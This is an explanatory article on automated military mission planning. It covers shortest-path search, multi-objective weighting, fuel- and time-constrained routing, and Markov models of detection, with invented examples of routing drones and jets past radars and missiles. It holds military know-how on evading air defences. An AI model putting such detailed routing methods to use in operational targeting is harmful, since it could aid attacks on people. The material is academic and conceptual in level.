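# Mission purpose in automated planning of aircraft and routes

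## What a mission planner is given and what it decides

Automated mission planning uses software to choose an aircraft's route, height and speed, and sometimes which aircraft will fly. On a military flight, the fastest route may pass in front of an opponent, and the best hidden one may take more fuel than the aircraft holds. Whether speed or concealment matters more depends on the mission purpose, which is the change the flight should bring about in the world or in somebody's knowledge. A search algorithm works on numbers, so somebody has to turn the purpose into quantities and conditions it can use. Here, "planner" means that algorithm, not the officers and operators who use it.

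### Purpose, task, objective, limit and means

Suppose a ground unit must cross a river tomorrow, and its commander needs to know whether a certain bridge can carry vehicles. Finding this out is the purpose. The staff decide that a drone should photograph the bridge. This is the task, the action meant to serve the purpose. The operator then asks for the route with the least risk to the drone. Risk becomes the objective, the quantity that the planner minimizes (or, in other cases, maximizes). The drone must also return before its fuel runs out. This is a limit, which the technical literature calls a constraint, and every acceptable plan must meet it. The result is the means, a particular drone flying through a particular valley at a set height and time.

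A drone can complete its task without answering the commander's question. A photograph from straight above may show an intact road surface but not the cracked pier underneath, so the commander still does not know whether to send the trucks. The picture has little information value, meaning that it does little to reduce uncertainty about the question someone needs answered. Conversely, a drone that never gets near the bridge but films loaded lorries driving off the far end may answer that question without completing its task.

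Operator intent is wider than the purpose and covers everything the responsible person wants from the flight, including the priorities and what must not happen. For example, the commander may not want anyone on the far bank to notice an interest in this bridge. The request above doesn't include that wish, so if nobody at the bridge can shoot, a minimal-risk route could well circle it in full view.

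### Airspace as a network

An aircraft can fly infinitely many curves between two points, so most planners represent the airspace as a graph, a set of waypoints (nodes) joined by flight segments (edges or arcs). Each segment has numerical values, typically for time, fuel and some measure of risk. A route is then a list of waypoints, and planners can compare routes by calculating with the values of their segments.

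Somebody has to decide where the waypoints go, and the choice affects both the size of the graph and the routes the search can find. The simplest option is a regular grid, but the number of cells rises quickly as the resolution gets finer. In an example from Gudaitis (1994), *Multicriteria Mission Route Planning Using a Parallel A\* Search*, a cube of airspace one kilometre on each side has 1,000 cells at a resolution of 100 metres and a million at 10 metres. Krozel (1988), in *Search Problems in Mission Planning and Navigation of Autonomous Aircraft*, draws the graph from the terrain instead. His segments run midway between neighbouring mountains, so each gap contains one path and the only decision at a junction is which gap to take next. This graph is small, but the search can only find routes that lie on it. In one of his examples, the best route on the graph heads towards a danger area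 and turns off just before entering, because that is where the graph has a junction. Krozel notes that a better path, with more clearance, may lie close by.

*Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems (UASs)* (2026) treats waypoint placement as a separate optimisation problem. It finds that nine waypoints are enough to meet its coverage conditions on a test map, though other sets of nine might do equally well. In *MOAR Planner* (2026), a system for drones that inspect infrastructure, each graph node represents both a position and a direction of flight, so the graph can reflect that a moving aircraft cannot turn on the spot.

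For the bridge, a very small network will do. All the numbers are invented.

| Segment | Minutes | Fuel units | Chance of safe passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to farm | 4 | 4 | 0.99 |
| Base to pass | 9 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Farm to pass | 3 | 5 | 0.98 |
| Pass to bridge | 6 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Farm to valley | 8 | 7 | 0.99 |
| Valley to bridge | 7 | 6 | 0.99 |

### Finding the best route through it

The standard method for finding the lowest-cost route through such a graph is Dijkstra's algorithm, named after the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. It keeps a list of waypoints with the lowest cost found so far for reaching each one. It repeatedly takes the waypoint with the lowest cost off the list and checks whether going through it gives a lower cost for any of its neighbours. Suppose that the cost is time, and that the farm is 4 minutes from the base and the pass is 9. The algorithm takes the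 farm first. The pass is only 7 minutes from the base by way of the farm, so the algorithm replaces the 9 with a 7, and it adds the valley at 12. It takes the pass next and adds the bridge at 13. The search continues because the valley is still on the list at 12 and might lead to a faster route to the bridge. The route through the valley takes 19 minutes, so the bridge stays at 13. The bridge is now the lowest entry left, and the fastest route is base, farm, pass, bridge.

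The method works because any stretch of a best route must itself be the best route between its two ends. If it were not, one could swap in the better stretch and improve the whole. It also requires that no segment has a negative cost. This is less of a formality than it sounds. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025), which describes a system that uses a language model to turn plain-language instructions into a graph, scores each step of a route as

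α × (cost of the segment) − (1 − α) × (reward at the next waypoint),

where the cost reflects such things as wind, air traffic and fuel, and α sets the balance between costs and rewards. A large enough reward makes a step negative, and Dijkstra's guarantee then no longer holds.

Dijkstra's algorithm spreads out in all directions, including away from the destination. A common refinement, A* (pronounced "A-star"), ranks each waypoint *n* by

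*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g* is the cost of getting there and *h* is an estimate of the cost still to come. As long as *h* never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* finds the same optimum, usually with less work. On a map of 24 mountains without threats, with straight-line distance as the estimate, Krozel found that A* examined 33 per cent of the waypoints, against 79 per cent for Dijkstra's algorithm. The advantage shrank once he added danger areas, and A* then examined 72 per cent as many waypoints as its rival did. Straight-line distance carries no information about where the danger is.

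Risk needs slightly different treatment from time because chances of safe passage multiply along a route, as they do in *Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems (UASs)*. The drone's chance of getting through is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 87 per cent, by the farm and the pass, and about 97 per cent by the valley. A shortest-path search adds segment costs, and logarithms turn products into sums, so if each segment with chance *p* has the cost −ln *p*, the route with the smallest total has the greatest chance of safe passage. The totals are 0.136 over the pass and 0.030 by the valley, so the valley is the safest route.

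The network has two sensible routes, one quicker and one safer. Both are non-dominated, meaning that no other plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The third route, straight to the pass, takes 15 minutes, burns more fuel than the route by the farm and is riskier, so there is no reason to choose it. Fuel may decide between the other two. If the return flight uses as much as the outward one, the valley route needs 34 units and the route by the farm 28. A drone with 30 units cannot use the valley, however safe it is. Finding the best route within a limit like this is a constrained shortest-path problem, which *APULSE* (2025) addresses for a ground vehicle with limited time.

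Multiplying the chances assumes that the segments are independent, which is doubtful if the same observer overlooks two of them. Simple sums also leave out how exposure, the accumulating chance that somebody detects or hits the aircraft, is spread along the route. Gudaitis points out that one unbroken minute in view of a radar is much worse than six separate spells of ten seconds, although both add up to the same total.

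### From hand-drawn routes to automatic ones

For a long time people did all of this by judgement. As late as 1994 Gudaitis, then a captain in the US Air Force, wrote that software helped crews to collect and format the data but that choosing the route was still mostly manual work. A pilot or navigator had to consider factors such as distance, refuelling, weather, terrain, radar, enemy aircraft and the number of targets, typically in the three hours or less between missions. In his account the planner gives each factor a weight, "consciously or unconsciously", and picks the route with the best total. A weight is a number for how much one factor counts against another. Two planners who use different weights will draw different routes from the same map, and Gudaitis complains that the results were inconsistent.

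Gudaitis made the weights explicit by combining distance and radar exposure into a single score, then used A* to search for the route with the lowest score. This also made the problem easier to compute. With the criteria kept separate, the problem is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows, whereas with a single score the work grows only with the square of the number of points. Test cases with 15 simulated radars took less than five minutes on a parallel computer with 16 processors. People still had to choose the weights, and Gudaitis concedes that they often do so arbitrarily or by trial and error. Automation therefore made planning faster and more consistent, and it let others inspect the judgement behind the weights, but it did not replace that judgement.

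Six years earlier, Krozel had outlined a more ambitious arrangement in a thesis at Purdue University for NASA's Ames Research Center. He divided the control of an aircraft with no pilot or remote operator into three layers of software named after human jobs. The top layer, the mission planner, starts from the overall goals and a general map and decides the order in which the aircraft should visit its destinations. Krozel treats this as a version of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a set of cities). The planner may have to follow rules such as "event A must not follow event B" or "leave nothing out". It passes subgoals to the navigator, which searches a detailed terrain graph for a path to each destination and sends the waypoints to the pilot layer, which moves the control surfaces and the engine. Goals and constraints pass down through the layers, and status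 reports pass back up. The system is a design rather than a working aircraft, as Krozel tested the searches for the upper two layers on example problems but only sketched the pilot layer.

In the tests, the navigator represents danger with a single number. It weights a segment inside a threat area ten times as heavily as one of the same length outside, so the search will accept a detour outside threat areas up to ten times as long as the dangerous stretch it replaces. The terrain does not determine this weight. A weight of two might be better for an expendable drone on an urgent mission, but the navigator cannot account for this because the mission planner does not send it the reason for the trip.

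### Why military orders include the reason

Military organisations have long faced a similar question about how much to tell a subordinate who will have to act out of the commander's sight, and they answer it with the commander's intent. In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the commander's initial intent is a short written description of how the commander sees the operation, including what the force must accomplish and the conditions it must establish. There is no fixed format, but NATO asks that it at least give the purpose of the main activities, say whether they run at the same time or one after another, identify which risks the commander does and does not accept, and relate all this to the objectives of the level above. The mission statement also combines task and purpose, setting out who is to do what, when, where and why.

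NATO uses some words differently from the technical literature. For NATO, an "objective" is an end that the force pursues, while in an algorithm it is a quantity to maximize or minimize. NATO also separates "ways" (actions) from "means" (resources), but in route planning it is convenient to count both the drone and its path as means. The closest NATO term to the planner's limits is "limitations" on the commander's freedom of action, which may come from international law, the mandate, conditions set by a contributing country, time or distance.

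Stating the purpose next to the task helps when the assumptions behind the task turn out to be wrong. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, held that no plan extends with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. NATO describes its approach, mission command, as "centralised intent and decentralised execution", and expects it to help a force adapt faster than its opponents. If fog covers the bridge, an operator who has only the order to photograph it can wait or go home, but one who also knows about tomorrow's crossing can look for lorries on the road beyond or ask whether another bridge would do.

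### The question of what a planner needs to know

People disagree about whether the same reasoning applies to software. Some hold that a planner needs only an objective and a set of limits, because people can work out beforehand what the purpose requires of a route and express it in those terms. Others hold that a planner that isn't given the reason for its instructions will eventually plan badly or unsafely, because nobody can foresee everything the objective and limits should cover.

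The two views differ most over replanning, which means changing the plan after the mission has begun because conditions or orders have changed. In Krozel's design, each layer compares the predicted state of the world with the state its sensors report. It corrects small differences directly and uses a pre-programmed response for a familiar emergency. For an unfamiliar emergency, a component called the diagnoser must "derive modified goals and constraints". On the first view, the diagnoser can do this from the original goals and constraints if people wrote them well, while on the second it would also need information about what the goals were for.

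## Turning a purpose into an objective and limits

Suppose the staff who need to know about the bridge can send a fast jet or a slow drone, and each can fly straight there or detour around places where somebody might detect it. The numbers are again invented.

| Option | Minutes to target | Chance of detection | Minutes of useful imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet direct | 20 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Jet detour | 32 | 0.35 | 2 |
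| Drone direct | 70 | 0.25 | 40 |
| Drone detour | 110 | 0.08 | 15 |

The best option depends on why the staff want the pictures. If a convoy is already on the road and will reach the bridge in half an hour, only the jet on the direct route can get there in time to warn it. If the convoy is an hour away, the jet can take the detour, which lowers its chance of detection from 60 to 35 per cent. If the commander wants to know how heavily the other side uses the bridge, the drone should fly direct and watch for 40 minutes, because two minutes of film show almost nothing about traffic. If the crossing is tomorrow and people on the far bank must not notice any interest in the bridge, the drone should take the detour, which lasts nearly two hours but has only an 8 per cent chance of detection.

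Each option in the table takes longer than the one above it but has a lower chance of detection. All four are therefore non-dominated, and none can be ruled out until somebody decides how much detection matters compared with time. People can give a planner these priorities by adding the objectives together with weights, by choosing one objective to optimize and setting limits on the others, or by ranking the objectives in order of importance.

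### Adding the objectives together

A weighted sum gives every plan *x* a single score:

score(*x*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*x*)

The *f*s are the plan's values on the objectives, such as minutes and chance of detection, and the *w*s are nonnegative weights. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest score, so anything people want more of, such as imaging time, gets a minus sign. This method is practical because it combines several objectives into one, as in Gudaitis's planner, and Dijkstra's algorithm still works provided that no segment's score is negative.

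Only the ratio between the weights affects the choice. With two objectives, the score for the bridge can therefore be

minutes + λ × (percentage points of detection),

where λ is the number of minutes that it is worth waiting to lower the chance of detection by one point. If λ is below 0.48, the lowest score belongs to jet direct. Between 0.48 and 2.89 it belongs to jet detour, and above 2.89 to drone detour.

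Drone direct never has the lowest score, because λ would have to be both above 3.8 and below 2.35. It takes 38 minutes longer than jet detour and lowers the chance of detection by 10 percentage points, so it scores better than jet detour only if λ is above 3.8. It is 40 minutes quicker than drone detour but raises the chance of detection by 17 points, so it scores better than drone detour only if λ is below 2.35. On a graph of time against detection, drone direct lies above the straight line from jet detour to drone detour. At 70 minutes, the line is at 21.8 per cent and drone direct is at 25. This puts drone direct in a non-convex part of the set of non-dominated options, and weighted sums cannot find points there, whatever the weights.

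The sum leaves out imaging, the main reason to send the drone straight there, but that only partly explains why it fails here. If each minute of imaging cancels one minute of waiting and λ is 1, the scores are 78, 65, 55 and 103, and drone direct has the best score. But a commander who has no interest in long imaging, has 75 minutes and wants the lowest chance of detection in that time would also choose drone direct, and no weights on time and detection can express that preference.

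Weights are also hard to interpret because they measure relative importance only when the objectives have similar magnitudes, as Puustinen (2013) points out in *Military Aircraft Routing with Multi-Objective Network Optimization and Simulation*, a master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland. Suppose the commander considers time and detection equally important, and the staff give both a weight of 1. The option with the lowest weighted sum still depends on the units. It is jet direct with time in minutes and detection as a fraction, jet detour with time in hours and detection as a fraction, and drone detour with time in hours and detection in per cent.

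Puustinen's remedy is to ask for trades instead of importance. The user describes two routes that would be equally acceptable, one with more of the first cost and the other with more of the second, and the software works out the weights from

*w*₁ / *w*₂ = (difference in cost 2) / (difference in cost 1).

In one example, a user would burn an extra 1,000 pounds of fuel to avoid flying 10 nautical miles within reach of a surface-to-air missile. A pound of fuel therefore has one hundredth the weight of a mile within reach. With n objectives, the user makes n − 1 such comparisons, and the other ratios follow from them. A commander who would wait 30 minutes longer to lower the chance of detection by 20 percentage points has a λ of 1.5 minutes per point. With that λ, the best option is the jet detour, whatever units are used.

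Even a well-chosen weight penalizes each unit of fuel or delay equally in every situation. It penalizes using a pound of fuel the same whether the tank is full or nearly empty, and ten minutes' delay the same before the convoy reaches the bridge as after. For many military purposes, the appropriate penalty depends on the situation. For example, a short delay matters much more if it makes a warning miss its deadline, because the warning is then worthless.

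### One objective with limits on the rest

A deadline is easier to express as a limit. The planner minimizes one objective and has to keep the others within bounds that people set:

minimize *f*₁(*x*) subject to *f*₂(*x*) ≤ *g*₂, …, *f*ₙ(*x*) ≤ *g*ₙ

"Least detection within 75 minutes" is an instruction of this kind. The deadline rules out drone detour, and drone direct has the lowest chance of detection among the other three plans. Other deadlines select the other plans: 25 minutes gives jet direct, 60 gives jet detour and 120 gives drone detour. The same method works for any non-dominated plan. Suppose the limits are set at that plan's own values on all objectives but one, and the planner minimizes the remaining objective. Any plan that met the limits and scored lower would dominate the original plan, which contradicts the assumption that it is non-dominated. So for every non-dominated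 plan, there are limits that lead a planner to it or to another plan with exactly the same values, but there aren't always weights that do so.

The drawback is that a small change in a limit can sharply change the result. With a limit of 70 minutes the chance of detection is 25 per cent, but with a limit of 69 it is 35, because the planner has to fall back on the jet. If the commander meant "about an hour and ten minutes" and a staff officer typed 69, that one minute raises the chance of detection by ten percentage points, and the plan doesn't show this. It therefore makes sense for a planner to show how much slightly looser limits would improve the result. Limits also don't reward finishing early. A planner set to minimize detection within 120 minutes will use 110 of them even if the commander would have liked the picture sooner.

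Several limits together may rule out every plan. None of the four options arrives within an hour with a chance of detection of 30 per cent or less. Somebody must then decide whether to allow ten more minutes or accept a chance of detection five percentage points higher, and they can't decide that from the two numbers in the instruction alone. The deadline has to stay if the convoy arrives in an hour, but it can be relaxed if somebody chose an hour because it was a round number.

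### Ranking the goals

Ranking avoids rates of exchange altogether. The planner first finds the best possible value on the most important objective, then searches only among the plans that reach it for the best value on the next:

*z*₁ = minimum of *f*₁(*x*)

*z*₂ = minimum of *f*₂(*x*) subject to *f*₁(*x*) ≤ *z*₁

*z*₃ = minimum of *f*₃(*x*) subject to *f*₁(*x*) ≤ *z*₁ and *f*₂(*x*) ≤ *z*₂

Ranking speed first selects the jet on the direct route, ranking imaging first selects the drone on the direct route, and ranking avoidance of detection first selects the drone on the detour. The jet on the detour is never selected because it isn't the best at any of the three, although it may be what a sensible person would send for the convoy an hour away.

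Strict ranking is too rigid for most purposes. If detection is ranked first, a route with a 7.9 per cent chance of detection beats one with 8.0 per cent even if it takes three hours longer, because lower-ranked objectives only break ties. The usual fix is to allow a tolerance on the higher-ranked objective. For example, a planner that accepts any plan within 15 minutes of the fastest and then minimizes the chance of detection chooses the jet detour.

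Another version gives each goal a target, and the planner minimizes the shortfall on the first goal, then on the second, and so on. Suppose the targets are at least 10 minutes of imaging, at most a 30 per cent chance of detection, and arrival within 35 minutes. No option meets all three. With the goals ranked in that order, the planner keeps both drone options, which meet the first two targets, and picks drone direct because it misses the third by less. If arrival comes first and imaging last, it keeps the two jet options and picks jet detour, which misses the detection target by 5 percentage points instead of 30. Unlike a set of limits, ranked targets always produce a plan if there is at least one option. The ranking determines which targets the planner favours when it can't meet them all, so whoever writes it needs to know what the mission is for.

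A planner can also combine these methods, for example by minimizing a weighted sum within limits or by applying a ranking only after every plan has met a legal restriction.

### Least risk within a fuel limit

Fuel is a natural candidate for a limit because running out ends the flight, while saving a little more seldom matters as long as the aircraft gets home. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School have built a series of route planners on this idea. In *Route optimization model for strike aircraft*, Lee (1995) minimizes the probability that radars detect an aircraft between take-off and target, within a fuel limit. His program produced near-optimal routes in about two to three minutes on test networks with 240,000 waypoints and more than two million segments.

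Lee's adviser, Kevin Wood, later returned to the problem with Royset and Carlyle. Their paper, *Routing Military Aircraft With A Constrained Shortest-Path Algorithm* (2009), minimizes the risk from ground-based threats such as surface-to-air missiles. This objective differs from Lee's because an opponent may detect an aircraft without being able to hit it. Their model uses a grid of waypoints and can treat risk, fuel and flight time each as the objective or as a limit. It applies to both crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

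One can measure risk by −ln *p*ₑ, as for the small network around the bridge, where *p*ₑ is the chance of surviving segment *e*. If *f*ₑ is the fuel for a segment and *g* is the fuel available, the problem is to

minimize the sum of −ln *p*ₑ over the route, subject to the sum of *f*ₑ ≤ *g*.

Without the fuel limit, Dijkstra's algorithm would solve this quickly, because it needs to keep only the lowest-risk route found so far to each waypoint. With the limit, a riskier route to a waypoint may use less fuel and be the only one that leaves enough to reach the target. The search therefore has to keep more partial routes, and their number can grow very fast. Carlyle, Royset and Wood (2007), in *Lagrangian Relaxation and Enumeration for Solving Constrained Shortest-Path Problems*, note that even one such limit makes the shortest-path problem NP-complete.

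Their algorithm begins by replacing the limit with a price, a technique that mathematicians call Lagrangian relaxation. A route may use as much fuel as it likes, but it pays a price λ for every unit over the limit and gets the same amount back for every unit under it. The score of a route becomes

(risk cost) + λ × (fuel used − fuel limit).

Each segment's score now includes its risk and its weighted fuel use, so an ordinary shortest-path search can find the route with the lowest score. A route within the fuel limit incurs no penalty, so its score is no higher than its risk. The lowest score over all routes is therefore a lower bound on the risk of any route within the limit. The algorithm varies the weight on fuel to raise this bound as far as possible. With one limit, it does this by repeatedly halving the interval that must contain the best weight.

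In the bridge example, suppose the aim is to minimise the chance of detection, in percentage points, with a time limit of 75 minutes. The floor is highest at a price of about 0.35 points per minute, where the scores are 41.0 for jet direct, 20.1 for jet detour, 23.3 for drone direct and 20.1 for drone detour. So no option that arrives within 75 minutes can have a chance of detection below 20.1 per cent. Jet detour arrives in time with a 35 per cent chance, so the best answer lies between 20.1 and 35 per cent, but the price does not determine where.

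No penalty weight will narrow this further, because drone direct lies in the dent that weighted sums cannot reach. So the algorithm lists every option whose score is no higher than 35. The best answer must be on the list, since its score cannot exceed its true value, which cannot exceed 35. Jet direct is left out because its score is 41.0. Drone detour is on the list but arrives too late. Drone direct is on the list, arrives in time and has a 25 per cent chance of detection, so it replaces jet detour as the best option found, and no options remain to check.

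On a real network the list of routes could be enormous, so the algorithm shortens it. It first deletes segments that no acceptable route could use. It then searches backwards from the target to find the smallest possible risk, fuel and score for finishing the route from each waypoint. Finally, it builds routes one segment at a time, using these minimums to abandon a partial route as soon as it is certain to run out of fuel or end up no better than the best route so far.

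With several limits, this deletion also catches conflicts that are easy to miss. Carlyle and colleagues give a small example that can be read in terms of fuel and time. The limits are two units of each, and the first segment uses one unit of each. Two segments lead from it to the destination. One uses one unit of fuel and two of time, and the other uses two of fuel and one of time. The first segment passes when each limit is checked separately, because one continuation meets the fuel limit and the other meets the time limit. But every complete route uses five units of fuel and time combined, and the limits allow only four. People who write limits one at a time can likewise miss that no route meets them all.

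In speed tests on random grids with one limit, their algorithm was often about ten times as fast as a leading alternative. The advantage varied with several limits, and on road and aircraft-routing networks. For the military routing problems, Royset and colleagues report finding near-optimal routes in a fraction of a second to 80 seconds on a personal computer. At that speed, a staff can solve the same problem many times under different limits, which is more informative than solving it once.

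### What more fuel and speed can buy

In one of their two cases, Royset and colleagues plan a route for a strike group of F/A-18s, which are carrier-based fighter and attack aircraft, flying at high altitude. The model searches for the route with the least risk from threats on the ground, within limits on fuel, flight time or both. Solving the problem with several different fuel limits shows how much the risk falls with extra fuel. In the invented results below, the aircraft fly at constant speed, and the fuel limit is the number of nautical miles they can cover.

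| Fuel limit (nautical miles) | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.60 |
| 330 | 0.90 |
| Higher limits | Levels off near 0.92 |

Ten per cent more fuel lowers the chance of failure from 40 per cent to 10 per cent. Results like these would arise if, with fuel for 300 miles, the group had to pass close to missile sites that a slightly longer route would avoid. Once the group has enough fuel for that detour, more fuel raises the chance of success by only two percentage points, because some risk remains however long the detour is.

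For an urgent mission, a commander would read the table from left to right. At constant speed, distance determines flight time, so the fuel limit is also a time limit. If the group has time for only 300 miles, the best available plan fails two times in five, and the commander has to decide whether the purpose justifies that risk. For a cautious mission, the commander would read from right to left. If the mission needs at least a 90 per cent chance of success, the smallest limit in the table that provides it is 330 miles.

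The urgent commander should also consider the second row. At an assumed speed of 480 knots, the extra 30 miles take less than four minutes. Few missions are so urgent that four minutes would make them too late, yet a planner that returned only the best route within a limit of 300 miles would not show this option. The cautious commander has little reason to set a limit above about 330 miles. For a real route, both should also remember that these probabilities are estimates, even though the arithmetic is exact, because the risks used to calculate them are estimated.

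At constant speed, the aircraft can use spare fuel only for a longer detour. If the network also contains a faster version of each segment, which uses more fuel, the planner can use the spare fuel to fly faster where missiles can reach the aircraft. Suppose that risk builds up in proportion to the time spent within reach. Flying such a segment 25 per cent faster then cuts its risk by a fifth. Applied to all the risk that remains at the plateau, this would raise the probability of success from 0.92 to about 0.935. These figures are only an illustration, but adding faster segments cannot make the best route worse at any fuel limit, because the slower ones are still available. The gain is likely to be smallest where fuel is tightest, because little is left for flying faster.

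When the aircraft's speed can also vary, a limit on fuel no longer guarantees an early arrival, because the aircraft might use the same amount of fuel to fly a short route fast or a long route slowly. For an urgent mission, people then need to set a separate limit on flight time. Without it, a planner that minimizes risk will pick a slow detour if it is safer and the fuel limit allows it.

The other case in Royset and colleagues is a drone flying at medium altitude. The model again minimizes risk from ground threats, with limits on fuel, flight time or both, and the same algorithm finds the route. Royset and colleagues also show that the algorithm can account for how tightly an aircraft can turn and can plan the outward and return flights together. Planning both flights together matters in both cases, because the safest route in may leave too little fuel for a safe route out.

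If the drone's task is surveillance, though, getting there and back safely is only part of what people want. Carlyle and colleagues define their limits as maximums on quantities that are never negative, such as fuel and minutes, and they require a route that visits no waypoint twice. These rules can't directly express "at least 30 minutes over the bridge", because that is a minimum and a circling drone passes the same points repeatedly. A planner can work around this, for example by adding an extra segment that stands for half an hour of circling. But somebody must first decide that half an hour is worth having, because the objective contains only risk and would otherwise favour leaving at once.

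### Four weighted objectives and a simulation

Puustinen takes nearly the opposite approach in his thesis. His program plans a flight to a ground target and back and puts everything into one sum:

*w*_D × distance + *w*_F × fuel + *w*_S × distance within reach of ground-based weapons + *w*_A × distance within reach of enemy aircraft

A modified version of Dijkstra's algorithm minimizes this sum. The only hard constraints on the route are no-fly zones and limits on the aircraft's climb and descent angles. He presents the four objectives as an improvement on earlier network models, which had one or two objectives and treated other concerns as constraints.

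Whether the weighted sum is an improvement depends on the purpose. The planner can choose a route that uses more fuel than the aircraft carries, so the user has to notice this and raise the weight on fuel. Distance and fuel also tend to rise together, so weighting both partly counts the same thing twice. Risk is measured as distance flown within a missile's reach, not as a probability, so ten miles at the edge count the same as ten miles through the middle. The sum also contains no probability of success that a commander could use to judge whether the mission is worth flying. But people can fairly easily say how much fuel they would use to avoid ten miles within a missile's reach, and few could make the same judgment about −ln *p*.

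Puustinen knows that weighted sums miss some non-dominated routes and doesn't expect users to get the weights right at the first attempt. Even small networks contain too many non-dominated routes to list, and users cannot know in advance what range of risk or fuel is achievable. The program therefore lets the user answer the trade-off questions, look at the resulting route on a map with its flight time and costs, and accept or reject it. If the user rejects the route, the program asks for new weights and searches again. Puustinen gives the example of a user rejecting a route because the flight takes too long, although time is not one of the four objectives in the weighted sum.

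The optimization also fixes the aircraft's speed at Mach 0.84 (84 per cent of the speed of sound), which is economical on fuel. An urgent mission can therefore have a shorter route, but the aircraft cannot burn more fuel to fly faster and spend less time in danger. Puustinen's fuel figures assume that the aircraft still carries its weapons on the way home, although it would be lighter and burn less without them, so that it can get back even if the crew never release them. He has thus allowed for a mission that fails to serve its purpose, but he has done so in the data, where a user who only adjusts the weights in the objective would not see it.

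Once the user accepts a route, a separate simulation tests it. A shortest-path search needs a score for every segment before it starts, but the danger from enemy interceptors depends on when they take off and how far they have flown by the time the attacking aircraft arrives. The danger from a missile depends on whether the attacking aircraft turns after the launch. The search therefore uses simplified models of both threats. The simulation follows the attacking aircraft along the route second by second and calculates where missiles and interceptors could reach it. If the results differ from those of the search, the user corrects the simplified models and repeats the search and simulation until they agree.

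This is a useful check on the risk figures that any of the methods above could adopt, since a limit on risk is only as good as the estimate behind it. It doesn't test the weights, so a route can pass the simulation and still reach the bridge after the convoy.

Puustinen also describes using the program to test an air force's own defences. The air force can enter them as the threats and ask for the best route through them. The search is the same, but instead of flying the route, the staff use it to find out which areas an attacker could reach with little risk, and then move their defences accordingly.

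## Routes for missions that must not be noticed

None of Puustinen's four objectives measures whether anybody notices the aircraft, so flying past a radar that has no weapon nearby adds no risk to a route's score. This is reasonable for an attack, which the other side will notice anyway. A commander who wants to hide an interest in the bridge from people on the far bank needs a different objective. The word "stealth" is too vague to define that objective, because people use it for at least four goals.

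One goal is survival, for which the planner minimizes the chance that a weapon hits the aircraft. Another is to keep the defence from tracking the aircraft closely enough to predict where it will be next. Avoiding detection is stricter, since a single radar echo or a glimpse by a sentry is enough to fail. Concealing interest depends on what observers conclude. They may watch a drone all afternoon without guessing that a bridge is the reason for its flight, so the planner should minimize how much they learn about the mission's purpose.

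A route with no chance of detection would serve all four goals. Usually some chance remains, and then the best route for one goal may be a poor one for another.

### The safer route and the less visible one

Suppose two routes lead to the bridge, with invented figures. On route X, the defence has a 0.5 chance of detecting the drone and, if it does, a 0.04 chance of shooting it down. On route Y, the chances are 0.15 and 0.20. Route X might cross open country far from any weapon, while route Y might follow a valley that hides the drone until it comes out close to one. If the defence can only hit a drone that it has detected, the overall chances of loss are

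X: 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02

Y: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03

Route X is safer, but the defence sees the drone less often on route Y. A commander who mainly wants the drone back should choose X. If a single detection would ruin the mission, the mission fails half the time on X and about one time in seven on Y.

Many missions lie between these cases. Suppose a detection does *d* times as much harm as the loss of the drone. The average harm is then 0.02 + 0.5*d* on X and 0.03 + 0.15*d* on Y, so Y is better if *d* is above 1/35. A commander who would rather lose one drone than have the defence detect 35 flights should therefore choose Y.

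Without such a weight, adding the two chances gives a meaningless number. For X the sum is 0.52, but the chance that something goes wrong is 0.5, because every loss happens on a flight that the defence has already detected.

### A model with five states

Estimating such chances for a whole route requires a model of how a defence gets from noticing an aircraft to hitting it. *Comparing Air Mission Routes from a Combat Survival Perspective* (Erlandsson and Niklasson, 2013) uses a Markov model, which describes a process that moves at random between a few states. The chance of each move depends on the present state but not on earlier ones. The five states are Undetected, Detected, Tracked, Engaged (the defence is using a weapon against the aircraft) and Hit. The process moves one state at a time, in either direction, except that it can never leave Hit.

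The possible moves depend on where the aircraft is. Outside all sensor and weapon areas, the process can only stay where it is or fall back towards Undetected. Inside a sensor area it can climb as far as Tracked, and only inside a weapon area can it reach Engaged and Hit. Within each area the rates of these moves are constant. If **p** is the list of the five probabilities, Λ the table of rates for an area and *t* the time the aircraft spends there, then

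**p**(on leaving) = **p**(on entering) × *e*^(Λ*t*)

The last term is a matrix exponential, which converts rates into probabilities over a period. The calculation starts with a probability of 1 for Undetected and repeats this step for each stretch of the route.

Erlandsson and Niklasson chose illustrative rates that don't describe any real system. Once the aircraft leaves a weapon area for open airspace, an engagement lasts one unit of time on average. Tracking lasts five, because a defence can extrapolate an aircraft's movement for a while after its sensors lose contact.

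The risk therefore depends on what happened earlier in the flight. With the rates for a weapon area, an aircraft that enters undetected has about a 0.07 per cent chance of being hit within one unit of time. If the defence is already tracking it, the chance is about 3.5 per cent, or some fifty times as high. This ratio falls if the aircraft stays longer.

The same effect explains the difference between the paper's two test routes. Route 1 passes through more sensor coverage and slightly more of a weapon area than Route 2, yet the aircraft's chance of survival is 96.0 per cent on Route 1 and 95.6 per cent on Route 2. On Route 2, the defence is more likely to be tracking the aircraft when it enters the weapon area.

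The defence has usually lost contact with the aircraft by the end of a route, so the probabilities at that point don't show how often it tracked the aircraft on the way. An aircraft that was tracked earlier can still be "Undetected" at the last waypoint. Erlandsson and Niklasson therefore run further copies of the model in which the process cannot leave a chosen state, such as Tracked. The final probability of that state is then the chance of reaching it at least once. They combine the chances of tracking and of a hit in a weighted sum. The tracking figures below are derived from these sums.

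| | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hit | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Chance of tracking at some point | 99% | 91% |
| Total with weights of 0.5 each | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| Total with 0.1 for tracking, 0.9 for a hit | 13.5 | 13.0 |

Route 1 is better if only hits count, but Route 2 is better once the weight on tracking exceeds about a twentieth of the weight on a hit. Although the survival figures don't show it, both routes are useless for a mission that must go undetected, because the chance of flying either one from start to finish without detection is too small to see on the paper's chart.

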